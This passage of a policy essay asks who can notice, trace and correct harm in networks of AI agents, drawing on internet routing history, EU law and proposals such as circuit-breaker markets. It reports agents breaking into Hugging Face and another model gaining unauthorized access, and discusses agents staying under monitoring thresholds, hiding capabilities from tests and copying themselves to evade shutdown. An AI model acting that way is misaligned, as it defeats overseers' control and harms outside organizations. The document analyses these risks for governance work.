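Chan and colleagues also want agents to report incidents involving other agents, because a company that runs one agent usually can't see how its output affects other agents. Such reports could cover agents on private computers, which no provider monitors. But agents could flood the system with convincing false reports. Companies might also withhold true reports to protect their reputations, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation.

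Their last proposal, rollbacks, would let someone void or reverse an agent's action. In the Lisbon booking, the four companies could agree in advance to reverse any payment that an independent reviewer found the user had not approved. She would get her money back without having to prove which company was at fault. Merchants would dislike not knowing which sales were final, and developers might take less care if somebody else paid for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance premiums and deductibles to limit this carelessness. Some harms, such as physical injuries, can't be reversed.

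The most serious problem with this program is that owners who intend harm, or want to avoid paying for it, have the most reason to stay out. An agent ID is useful only if other parties require one, and a website that requires one has to be able to tell an agent from a person or an ordinary program. Certificates can even attract untrustworthy companies. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

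Large companies may also prefer systems that don't work with their competitors'. A restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google, and an agent's reputation could be just as hard to move. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and cite BGP, the internet's routing protocol, as a warning that an insecure design can be very hard to replace once it is widely used. They also note that knowing who is behind an agent does not determine what that person owes.

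### A controlled market with circuit breakers

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a larger danger. They argue that AI with the full range of human abilities might first appear as a network of specialists, none of which has that range alone, so tests of individual agents would miss it. They propose having agents trade inside a controlled market, whose operator would decide what may pass between the market and the outside world.

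To enter, an agent would need an identity in a central directory, linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Before accepting high-stakes work, it would also have to deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent, the bond would go to the victim or to an insurance pool.

The market would also have circuit breakers, which automatically slow or stop activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would come in stages:

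1. The market raises the cost of transactions or limits the request rate for particular agents or one part of the market.
2. If the danger is greater, it pauses all nonessential activity.
3. A halt automatically triggers an investigation, and full activity resumes only after investigators have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Whether such a breaker would catch the three AI routers that kept switching specialists depends on its threshold. If a full cycle of six changes took ten minutes, the routers would make 36 changes an hour, which would trip a breaker set at 30 but not one set at 40. Slowing the routers down would not resolve the conflict between the three companies' preferences. The Lisbon booking would not trip any of these breakers, because it looks like an ordinary purchase.

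Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They therefore want triggers that change over time and are kept secret from participants. This makes a halt harder to evade but also harder to challenge, since a suspended company could not check whether the operator had applied the rule fairly.

A more basic objection is that the market works only if somebody runs it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their framework needs some central enforcement. They warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and then disable the safeguards or use them against others. The proposal would also do nothing about agents outside the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes an unplanned economy with open boundaries as the default outcome. Safety checks take computing power and time, so owners would join only if customers, insurers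 or a law gave them a reason.

### What EU law allows authorities to order

The EU's AI Act gives authorities their most direct powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Act applies to providers based elsewhere if they offer their models in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

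A recall could affect every service that depends on the model, including services the Commission has never heard of. But it is a poor remedy for the Lisbon booking, because B's and C's agents may use different models, and both models may work as intended. The Commission also has limited staff for technical work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

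Article 25 is the part of the Act that comes closest to governing a delegation chain. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. This would help with tracing, but in July the EU postponed most of the duties in Chapter III, which includes Article 25. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those duties now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and on August 2, 2028, for systems that are safety components of products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the compliance problems behind the amendment to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Hotel bookings are not on the high-risk list, so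 Article 25 would not help the Lisbon user even after these duties start.

The same amendment expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to cover certain AI systems that a model's own provider offers. An agent that another company builds on the same model will often fall under a national authority, so a single delegation chain could have several supervisors.

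Incident reporting is more promising for harm that arises between companies. Under *Article 73* of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents that their systems cause "directly or indirectly". These include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, with an outer limit of 15 days in most cases. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. If two companies each reported an incident involving the other's agent, an authority could notice the connection even if neither had found a fault of its own.

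This works only if each company recognizes that its system may have contributed, and a company that finds a correctly completed order in its logs has little reason to suspect that. The duty in Article 73 may also have little practical effect before December 2027, because the article is outside the postponed chapter but the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are inside it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

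### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents harmed another company, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI could shut them down and change its evaluations without anyone else's permission. Hugging Face could also act to keep them out of its systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Identifying the decisive agent might be impossible, but it would make little difference to who was responsible, because one company had started all the agents and set their limits. Investigators and courts therefore knew whom to question. The Lisbon booking involved only a few agents, but they had different owners.

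OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the EU, although *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required one. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

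Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers may not cover an incident with a known owner and a known victim, because it happened before the model was on the market.

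California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The court has not decided the case. This argument would be much harder to make about the Lisbon booking, because a plaintiff would have to show that a particular company should have foreseen how another company would interpret "authorized".

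### US powers, Singapore's guidance and NIST's standards

US authorities rely largely on general powers that predate AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict who may receive a model. State attorneys general can sue, as California did, and victims can claim damages for negligence. All of these actions target identifiable companies. A negligence claim can succeed against several companies at once if each was careless, but it fails if each took reasonable care.

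In a voluntary framework published in January 2026, Singapore's government asked organizations to keep people accountable for what their AI agents do. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents that lists ten broader principles, including traceable identity, interruptibility and "multi-agent stability". The last of these covers the risk that a group of agents can fail together, which few legal rules address. But the principles do not give anyone the authority to stop a group of agents that belong to different companies.

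In early 2026, NIST began an initiative on agent standards that includes work on security and identity. NIST can bring companies together to agree on a common format, which is much of what Reid and colleagues find missing. It can't compel private companies to use the format, but government buyers could require it in contracts, as they have begun to do for route security.

| Measure | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach harm with no decisive contributor? |
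|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Model providers | In force | Only by acting against a whole model |
| EU incident reports under Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In force on paper, with uncertain effect | Possibly, since indirect causes count |
| EU supplier agreements under Article 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Postponed | It could help investigators trace the harm |
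| US consumer protection and negligence law | The companies that an authority or victim sues | In force | Only if a company acted unfairly or carelessly |
| Singapore's framework and principles | Nobody | Published | They address it but can't compel a remedy |
| NIST's agent standards | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | In development | They could help investigators trace the harm |

### Paying for harm when nobody is at fault

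The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise from a whole system of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a model. A victim can sue a firm for what its employees did together, without proving which employee was decisive. This would work for OpenAI's 700 agents, but the companies in the Lisbon booking have no common owner, no shared assets and no agreement to accept liability for one another. A law that treated them as one firm would have to define which companies belong to the group, and the router may choose a different group for the next customer.

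A simpler rule would make one company responsible to the customer, whoever was at fault. EU law already does this for package holidays, where the organizer is responsible for the airlines and hotels it books. Company A could have the same role in an agent network. It would refund the customer and then try to recover the money from B, C or D under its contracts with them. At an invented failure rate of one booking in 10,000, refunds of €580 each would add about six cents to the cost of a booking, not counting false claims and legal costs.

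Such a rule would give A a financial reason to find out which pairs of agents cause disputes and stop pairing them. It might also make A favor a few large specialists that can repay it over small ones. If a chain has no router, or its router has no money, the insurance proposed by Tomašev and colleagues could compensate victims instead. Insurers would pay without waiting for anyone to establish fault, and could refuse to cover agents that lack basic controls. But they would need records of past failures to set prices, and most of those records are held by the companies where the failures happened.

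## Which lessons from the internet carry over

Insurers, courts and regulators can act only after somebody has noticed a harm and traced it. In the cases so far, whoever noticed and traced the harm rarely had the power to stop it.

| Case | Who noticed | Who traced the cause | Who stopped it | Who repaired the damage | Who acted against a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube hijack, 2008 | Apparently YouTube's staff | Operators, from public route records | PCCW, the culprit's provider | Little to repair once the false route was gone | Address holders and large carriers, years later, with signed records |
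| Softaculous hijack, 2026 | Apparently Softaculous | Softaculous and Madory, from route records | Hetzner, with a competing route | Customers, who had to check their own systems | Not recorded |
| Wedgie (worked example) | The operator whose backup link stays busy | No single operator can | That operator, sometimes with another's help | Little to repair | Neighbors, if they pass on the "backup only" request |
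| DigiNotar, 2011 | A user in Iran | Fox-IT | Browser makers | Customers found new issuers; nobody could undo the interception | Google, with public certificate logs |
| Symantec, 2015–2018 | Google and an independent researcher | Google and Symantec | Google, Mozilla and Apple | Site operators, who replaced certificates | The same browser makers, by ending their trust |
| McColo, 2008 | Spam researchers | The same researchers | Two carriers | Nobody on record | Nobody; spam recovered in about four months |
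| Conficker, 2009 | Security researchers | Researchers who decoded the worm | Domain registries, in part | Mostly nobody; millions of computers stayed infected | Registries, by blocking names every day |
| Bitcanal, 2018 | Spamhaus and Guilmette | Operators, from public route records | Carriers and exchanges, one by one | Not recorded | The same carriers, by refusing it service |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | An engineer at a company that used it | The same engineer | PyPI | Each affected user | LiteLLM, by changing how it publishes |
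| Malicious skills on ClawHub, 2026 | Outside security firms | The same firms | ClawHub, for new downloads only | Not recorded | ClawHub, with scanners that miss some |
| Moltbook's open database, 2026 | Wiz and another researcher | Wiz | Moltbook's founder | Moltbook for its own keys, users for the rest | Moltbook, with the same fixes |

No party took all five steps in any of these cases. Google came closest in the Symantec case, because it could search the certificate logs and made the browser. Users usually did the repair themselves, if anyone did.

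These corrections depended on conditions that may not hold for AI services.

### Public routes and private calls

Outsiders could trace the YouTube hijack because a false route attracts traffic only if the hijacker announces it to other networks. But when one AI service calls another, as when company B's planning agent messages C's hotel service in the Lisbon booking, nobody else has to see the message.

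Certificates were also hard for outsiders to find until browser makers began rejecting any that issuers had not logged. Model providers or payment companies could refuse unlogged requests in the same way. But requests may contain a customer's files and passwords, unlike certificates, which contain little that their owners want to hide. To protect that data, a public log could store only fingerprints of the requests, which would let a company later prove what it had sent. This would help with tracing, but nobody could notice a harm from the fingerprints alone.

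Even someone with full access might not understand the messages. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift from ordinary language toward compact formats that people can't read without special tools, and that in open environments nobody is responsible for preventing this. A company can make its agents attach a readable explanation to their messages, but that explanation may not match the agents' reasoning.

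This condition carries over only if companies build the public record, which for privacy reasons would reveal less than route collectors do.

### False claims and harmful meaning

A network can now check a signed record to see whether Pakistan Telecom had a right to announce YouTube's addresses. Deciding whether an agent's advice was reckless takes judgment, and judgments can differ. ClawHub's three scanners, for example, gave conflicting results on more than a third of the skills they had all examined.

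Still, much misconduct by AI services is as easy to check as a false route. If a relay alters a tool call, comparing the call with the original would reveal the change. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. The server gained trust over 15 versions before its publisher added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A reviewer could have found this by comparing two versions of the code, without deciding what makes software harmful in general.

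Internet operators also needed judgment at times. McColo's carriers had to decide whether hosting the computers that directed spam was bad enough to justify cutting McColo off.

The internet's methods therefore carry over to checking who sent a message, whether anyone changed it, where copies went and what the customer paid, but not to interpreting what the message means. Testing only partly fills this gap. Reid and colleagues point out that one example proves an agent has a capability, but no practical number of tests proves that it lacks one if the agent has a reason to hide it.

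Checks on meaning would also need frequent revision. A leaked route looks much as it did 20 years ago. But Bucknall and colleagues note that developers update the models behind agents every few months. Each update may remove weaknesses or introduce new ones.

### Withdrawing a route and undoing an action

YouTube's traffic returned when PCCW withdrew the false route. But switching off an agent doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying for a room.

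Some false routes also did lasting damage, so the contrast is only partial. Softaculous's customers still had the malicious update after the hijack ended, and the thief who rerouted Celer Bridge's visitors kept the money. Some agents' actions, such as placing a hold on a hotel room, are easy to reverse. The need for separate repair depends on whether the harm was an interruption or a completed act. Most of the internet's routing failures were interruptions. Agents are useful because they complete tasks, so more of their failures will need separate repair.

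Harmful instructions can also remain after their source is removed. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical shared tool whose answers begin to include hidden commands. One agent summarizes an answer for a colleague's agent, which passes the summary to a partner company, and within hours the commands are running in dozens of organizations. Withdrawing the tool would not remove the summaries. Similarly, disconnecting McColo did not clean any of the infected computers.

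This condition mostly fails for AI services, but companies can make it true more often by choosing reversible actions. If C's service had placed a 24-hour hold on the Lisbon room before buying it, the user could have canceled at no cost. But some rooms would sell to somebody else during such delays, and hotels would carry more holds that don't lead to a purchase.

### Disconnection and new names

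Bitcanal lost its connections in 15 days and could not easily replace them, because a network needs addresses, a registered number and at least one carrier willing to serve it. An AI service needs much less. Reid and colleagues observe that without an identity system, an agent that cheats can present itself as a different agent next time.

Offenders on the internet also returned, as McColo did within days. AI services also have suppliers that can refuse them, including model providers, payment companies and cloud hosts, but these are easier to replace than a carrier. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that an OpenRouter customer switches models by changing one string of text. This makes it easy for customers to drop a bad service, but also for that service to replace a model provider that has dropped it.

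An agent might eventually operate without a willing owner. Reid and colleagues discuss "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. Nobody would then have the authority to stop every copy. They suggest limiting what any agent can spend and how many copies it can start, and using less capable models where possible.

Disconnection works when the offender loses something hard to replace. For an AI service, this could be a verified legal identity, a deposit or a long record of good work. A good record alone is weak protection, because the Postmark server's publisher was able to build one and then exploit it. A company can limit the damage by capping how much its agents may do with any unfamiliar service, so a newcomer gains little by cheating once and returning under another name.

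### Trust among operators

Mathew interviewed more than 30 people who helped build or run the early internet. Many told him that "everybody trusted everybody" in the research community that ran the NSFNET, and he thinks BGP's lack of security partly reflects this. Engineers at rival carriers still rely on personal trust when they repair routing faults. That trust may not carry over to AI agents, because their owners may be strangers with no colleague in common to call.

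The internet also outgrew its founders' small community. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the arrival of millions of new users then made a security model based on trust obsolete. But carriers had years to build professional groups such as NANOG. MCP reached about 70,000 servers in 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to connect a similar number of computers.

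The leading AI companies do have something like an operators' community. Their employees sit together on the committees that govern MCP, and one core maintainer of MCP also sits on the two main committees of the foundation that oversees it. These ties could help the companies respond to an emergency together, but they do little for somebody who runs an agent at home or publishes one small tool.

A shared interest is also harder to find among AI companies than among internet carriers. Every carrier loses if routing collapses, so even competitors have a reason to help. But if B's agent misunderstands C's service, A and D may lose nothing, and B's competitors may gain customers. AI companies will probably cooperate most against threats to all of them, such as stolen credentials or a poisoned registry, and least on misunderstandings that cost each of them a few refunds.

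### Reaction times

The YouTube hijack and the LiteLLM attack each lasted more than two hours. Agents can do much more in that time. If a faulty booking agent made one wrong €580 purchase every ten seconds, it would make 480 of them, worth €278,400, in the 80 minutes YouTube took to respond.

People were never fast enough to stop a false route from spreading. A false route for YouTube spread in about two minutes. The networks that escaped the 2019 Verizon leak had set their equipment in advance to reject impossible paths. People then did the slower work of tracing the fault and persuading someone to fix it.

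The same division of labor suits AI services. A limit of 30 purchases an hour would cut the faulty agent's total from 480 purchases to 40, worth €23,200, before anyone had looked at it. Somebody has to choose the limit, and a busy travel company might make 30 purchases an hour on an ordinary day. The limit would also have to apply to purchases across the whole service, since each affected user might see only one wrong booking.

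AI can also speed up the human part, as a coding agent did for the engineer who found the LiteLLM malware. Companies can therefore meet this condition if they set automatic limits before a failure and keep people available afterwards. This approach is less promising for slow harms such as the Lisbon misunderstanding, which would never reach a limit.

### Are there gatekeepers?

Browser makers could discipline certificate issuers because nearly everyone reaches websites through a browser. For AI services, the companies best placed to act as gatekeepers are the largest model makers, routers and cloud hosts, along with those that control the protocols.

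Model provision is concentrated when measured in dollars. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together had almost 90% of the $37 billion enterprise market by the end of 2025.

Spending on OpenRouter also became more concentrated among model makers. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analyzed OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026 using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for model makers' shares of spending rose from 1,996 to 3,436, roughly the change from five equal companies to three.

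Measured in tokens, the market became less concentrated, with the same index falling from 1,509 to 1,117, about the level nine equally sized companies would produce. In one week of April 2026, closed models accounted for 85% of spending but only 52% of tokens. Open-weight models accounted for the rest. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models, and their makers can't recall them. A gatekeeper that controls most of the spending may therefore control only about half of the activity.

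Routing has one large company, OpenRouter, but it isn't a bottleneck because most AI use doesn't pass through it. *KeyPooling* (2026) reports that OpenRouter has more than 10 million users. In a panel of over 70,000 businesses, about half of those that bought this type of service used OpenRouter. But Borri and colleagues estimated that it handled only about 2% of the world's tokens in May 2026. By October, its traffic was about seven times as large, at 164 trillion tokens a week (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*). Its share may now be higher, depending on how fast total use has grown.

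CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure. Their share was 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and 61% two years before that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). But two new competitors, Anthropic and SpaceX, entered the top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). These figures cover all cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to who hosts AI.

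Control over the protocols is the most concentrated of all. The Agentic AI Foundation oversees both MCP and A2A. Bucknall and colleagues found that its charter allows at most eight top-tier members, and the same eight have held those places since it began: Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, and all other members together have one seat. MCP's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. At the IETF, ten randomly chosen participants appoint most of the leaders, and participants can start a process to remove them. (Critics say that large companies dominate the IETF anyway, by paying employees to take part.)

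### Is the network unowned in practice?

A few companies could each stop a large part of the network, but none could stop all of it. Even a big model maker has less power over an AI service than Google had over Symantec, because the service can usually switch to another model, while a website can't choose its visitors' browser. In this respect, a model maker is more like one of Bitcanal's carriers, whose refusal mattered only when the others also refused.

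A refusal would still cause disruption, judging by Borri and colleagues' data. Seven in ten OpenRouter accounts used at least two providers, but only 36% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one model. Its owner could switch quickly, but the new model might behave differently and need new tests. If the three largest model makers all refused a customer, the effect would be much closer to that of a browser maker's ban. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could raise problems under competition law.

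Gatekeepers may also decline to act. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official developer kits pass a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could influence the file could run any program. Anthropic replied that application developers are responsible for protecting the file, which MCP treats as trusted. The proposed fix would have broken startup for every existing server launched this way.

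Another weakness, in how MCP registers applications, has already proved hard to remove. Many developers could not implement the original method correctly, and one study of servers that check users' permissions found a flaw related to it in 96.6% of those it tested. MCP adopted a different method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

Once a fix exists, gatekeepers could perhaps spread it much as HTTPS spread. Bucknall and colleagues credit the adoption of HTTPS to free certificates, browser warnings and official requirements, such as the US government's order that all federal websites support it by the end of 2016. For MCP, they suggest free automatic scans of servers, developer kits that warn about unverified servers, and large customers that insist on certification. These methods would work well against known faults in a single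 service, but separate scans of B's and C's agents would have found no fault in either.

The internet has gatekeepers even though no one owns it, and they are its most useful lesson for AI services. Mathew aptly describes the internet as "distributed", with several centers of power, and argues that designers should decide in advance what such centers are for and who holds them to account. Bucknall and colleagues see a tension here, because a small group of leaders may be able to put security first more quickly than an open process could, but outsiders have no way to remove leaders who don't.

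### Should AI systems imitate the internet?

Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, argue in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM) that AI should imitate the internet's design. They recommend simple common interfaces, separate layers that can each improve independently, and a simple core with the intelligence at the edges. They also want an "IETF for AI" and neutral registries for models and agents. They acknowledge that a few big companies control AI today.

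Their proposals would make parts of correction easier. A neutral registry could make agents easier to trace, and a common standard could define words like "authorized". But the proposals are mainly meant to promote growth and compatibility, and a more compatible network would contain more chains like the Lisbon booking.

Some of the analogies are weaker when messages cause actions. Tatipamula and Cerf call for an equivalent of TCP's retransmissions, in which a computer resends lost data. Resending a lost piece of a web page is harmless, but resending a payment order may charge the customer twice, unless the recipient can recognize the duplicate. Keeping the core plain would also give up the router as a place to check what passes between services. Neutral registries would be poor enforcers, as RIPE NCC showed when it refused to withdraw Russian members' addresses.

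*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the problems that are new. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. Conflict can occur even if every agent serves its principal faithfully, because the principals may want incompatible things. Small errors can also build up across a network, and a group of agents may have dangerous abilities that no member has alone.

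Some of these problems can arise without AI agents, as BAD GADGET and wedgies show. Hammond and colleagues accept that the factors behind such failures are not specific to AI, and they recommend learning from other systems with many independent parties, such as financial markets. But they argue that AI changes the form of these risks and the available remedies. Agents adapt to one another, and their owners can copy them easily. Unlike BGP routers, they also communicate in language that can persuade or mislead.

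The two positions are compatible on most practical questions. The internet's history helps explain incentives, including who has a reason to act, who can refuse service and why a known fix may spread slowly. It is a poor guide to finding harm in the meaning of messages, because routing never required that. Bucknall and colleagues use the internet more as a warning than as a model. They think we should expect securing AI agents to be at least as hard as adding security to the internet after it was built.

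### Who could correct the Lisbon booking?

The user would notice the charge first. She could dispute it with her bank, which might return the money without finding the cause. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the booking is miscoordination, because all four companies' agents were trying to serve her.

B and C could fix the misunderstanding in an afternoon, but only if somebody showed them both sides. If their agents run on the same company's model, that company receives both B's message and C's interpretation of it, and may be the only outsider that does. But it has no particular reason to compare them, and its contracts may forbid it from doing so. A cloud host could shut down either agent, but that would also interrupt thousands of correct bookings. The Agentic AI Foundation could add separate terms to A2A for permission to hold and permission to buy. This would reach far more companies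 than an agreement between B and C, but companies could still use the terms incorrectly.

A and D are in the best position to correct misbehavior, particularly if they belong to one owner, as was planned for OpenRouter and Stripe. That owner could see that bookings routed from B to C led to unusually many payment disputes. It could then stop the pairing, refund the customers and require clearer terms before allowing it again. But the owner could also cut off a competitor's hotel service and call it a safety measure, and the hotel service would have nobody independent to appeal to. And if B's agent called C's service directly and paid another way, the owner wouldn't see the booking or the payment.
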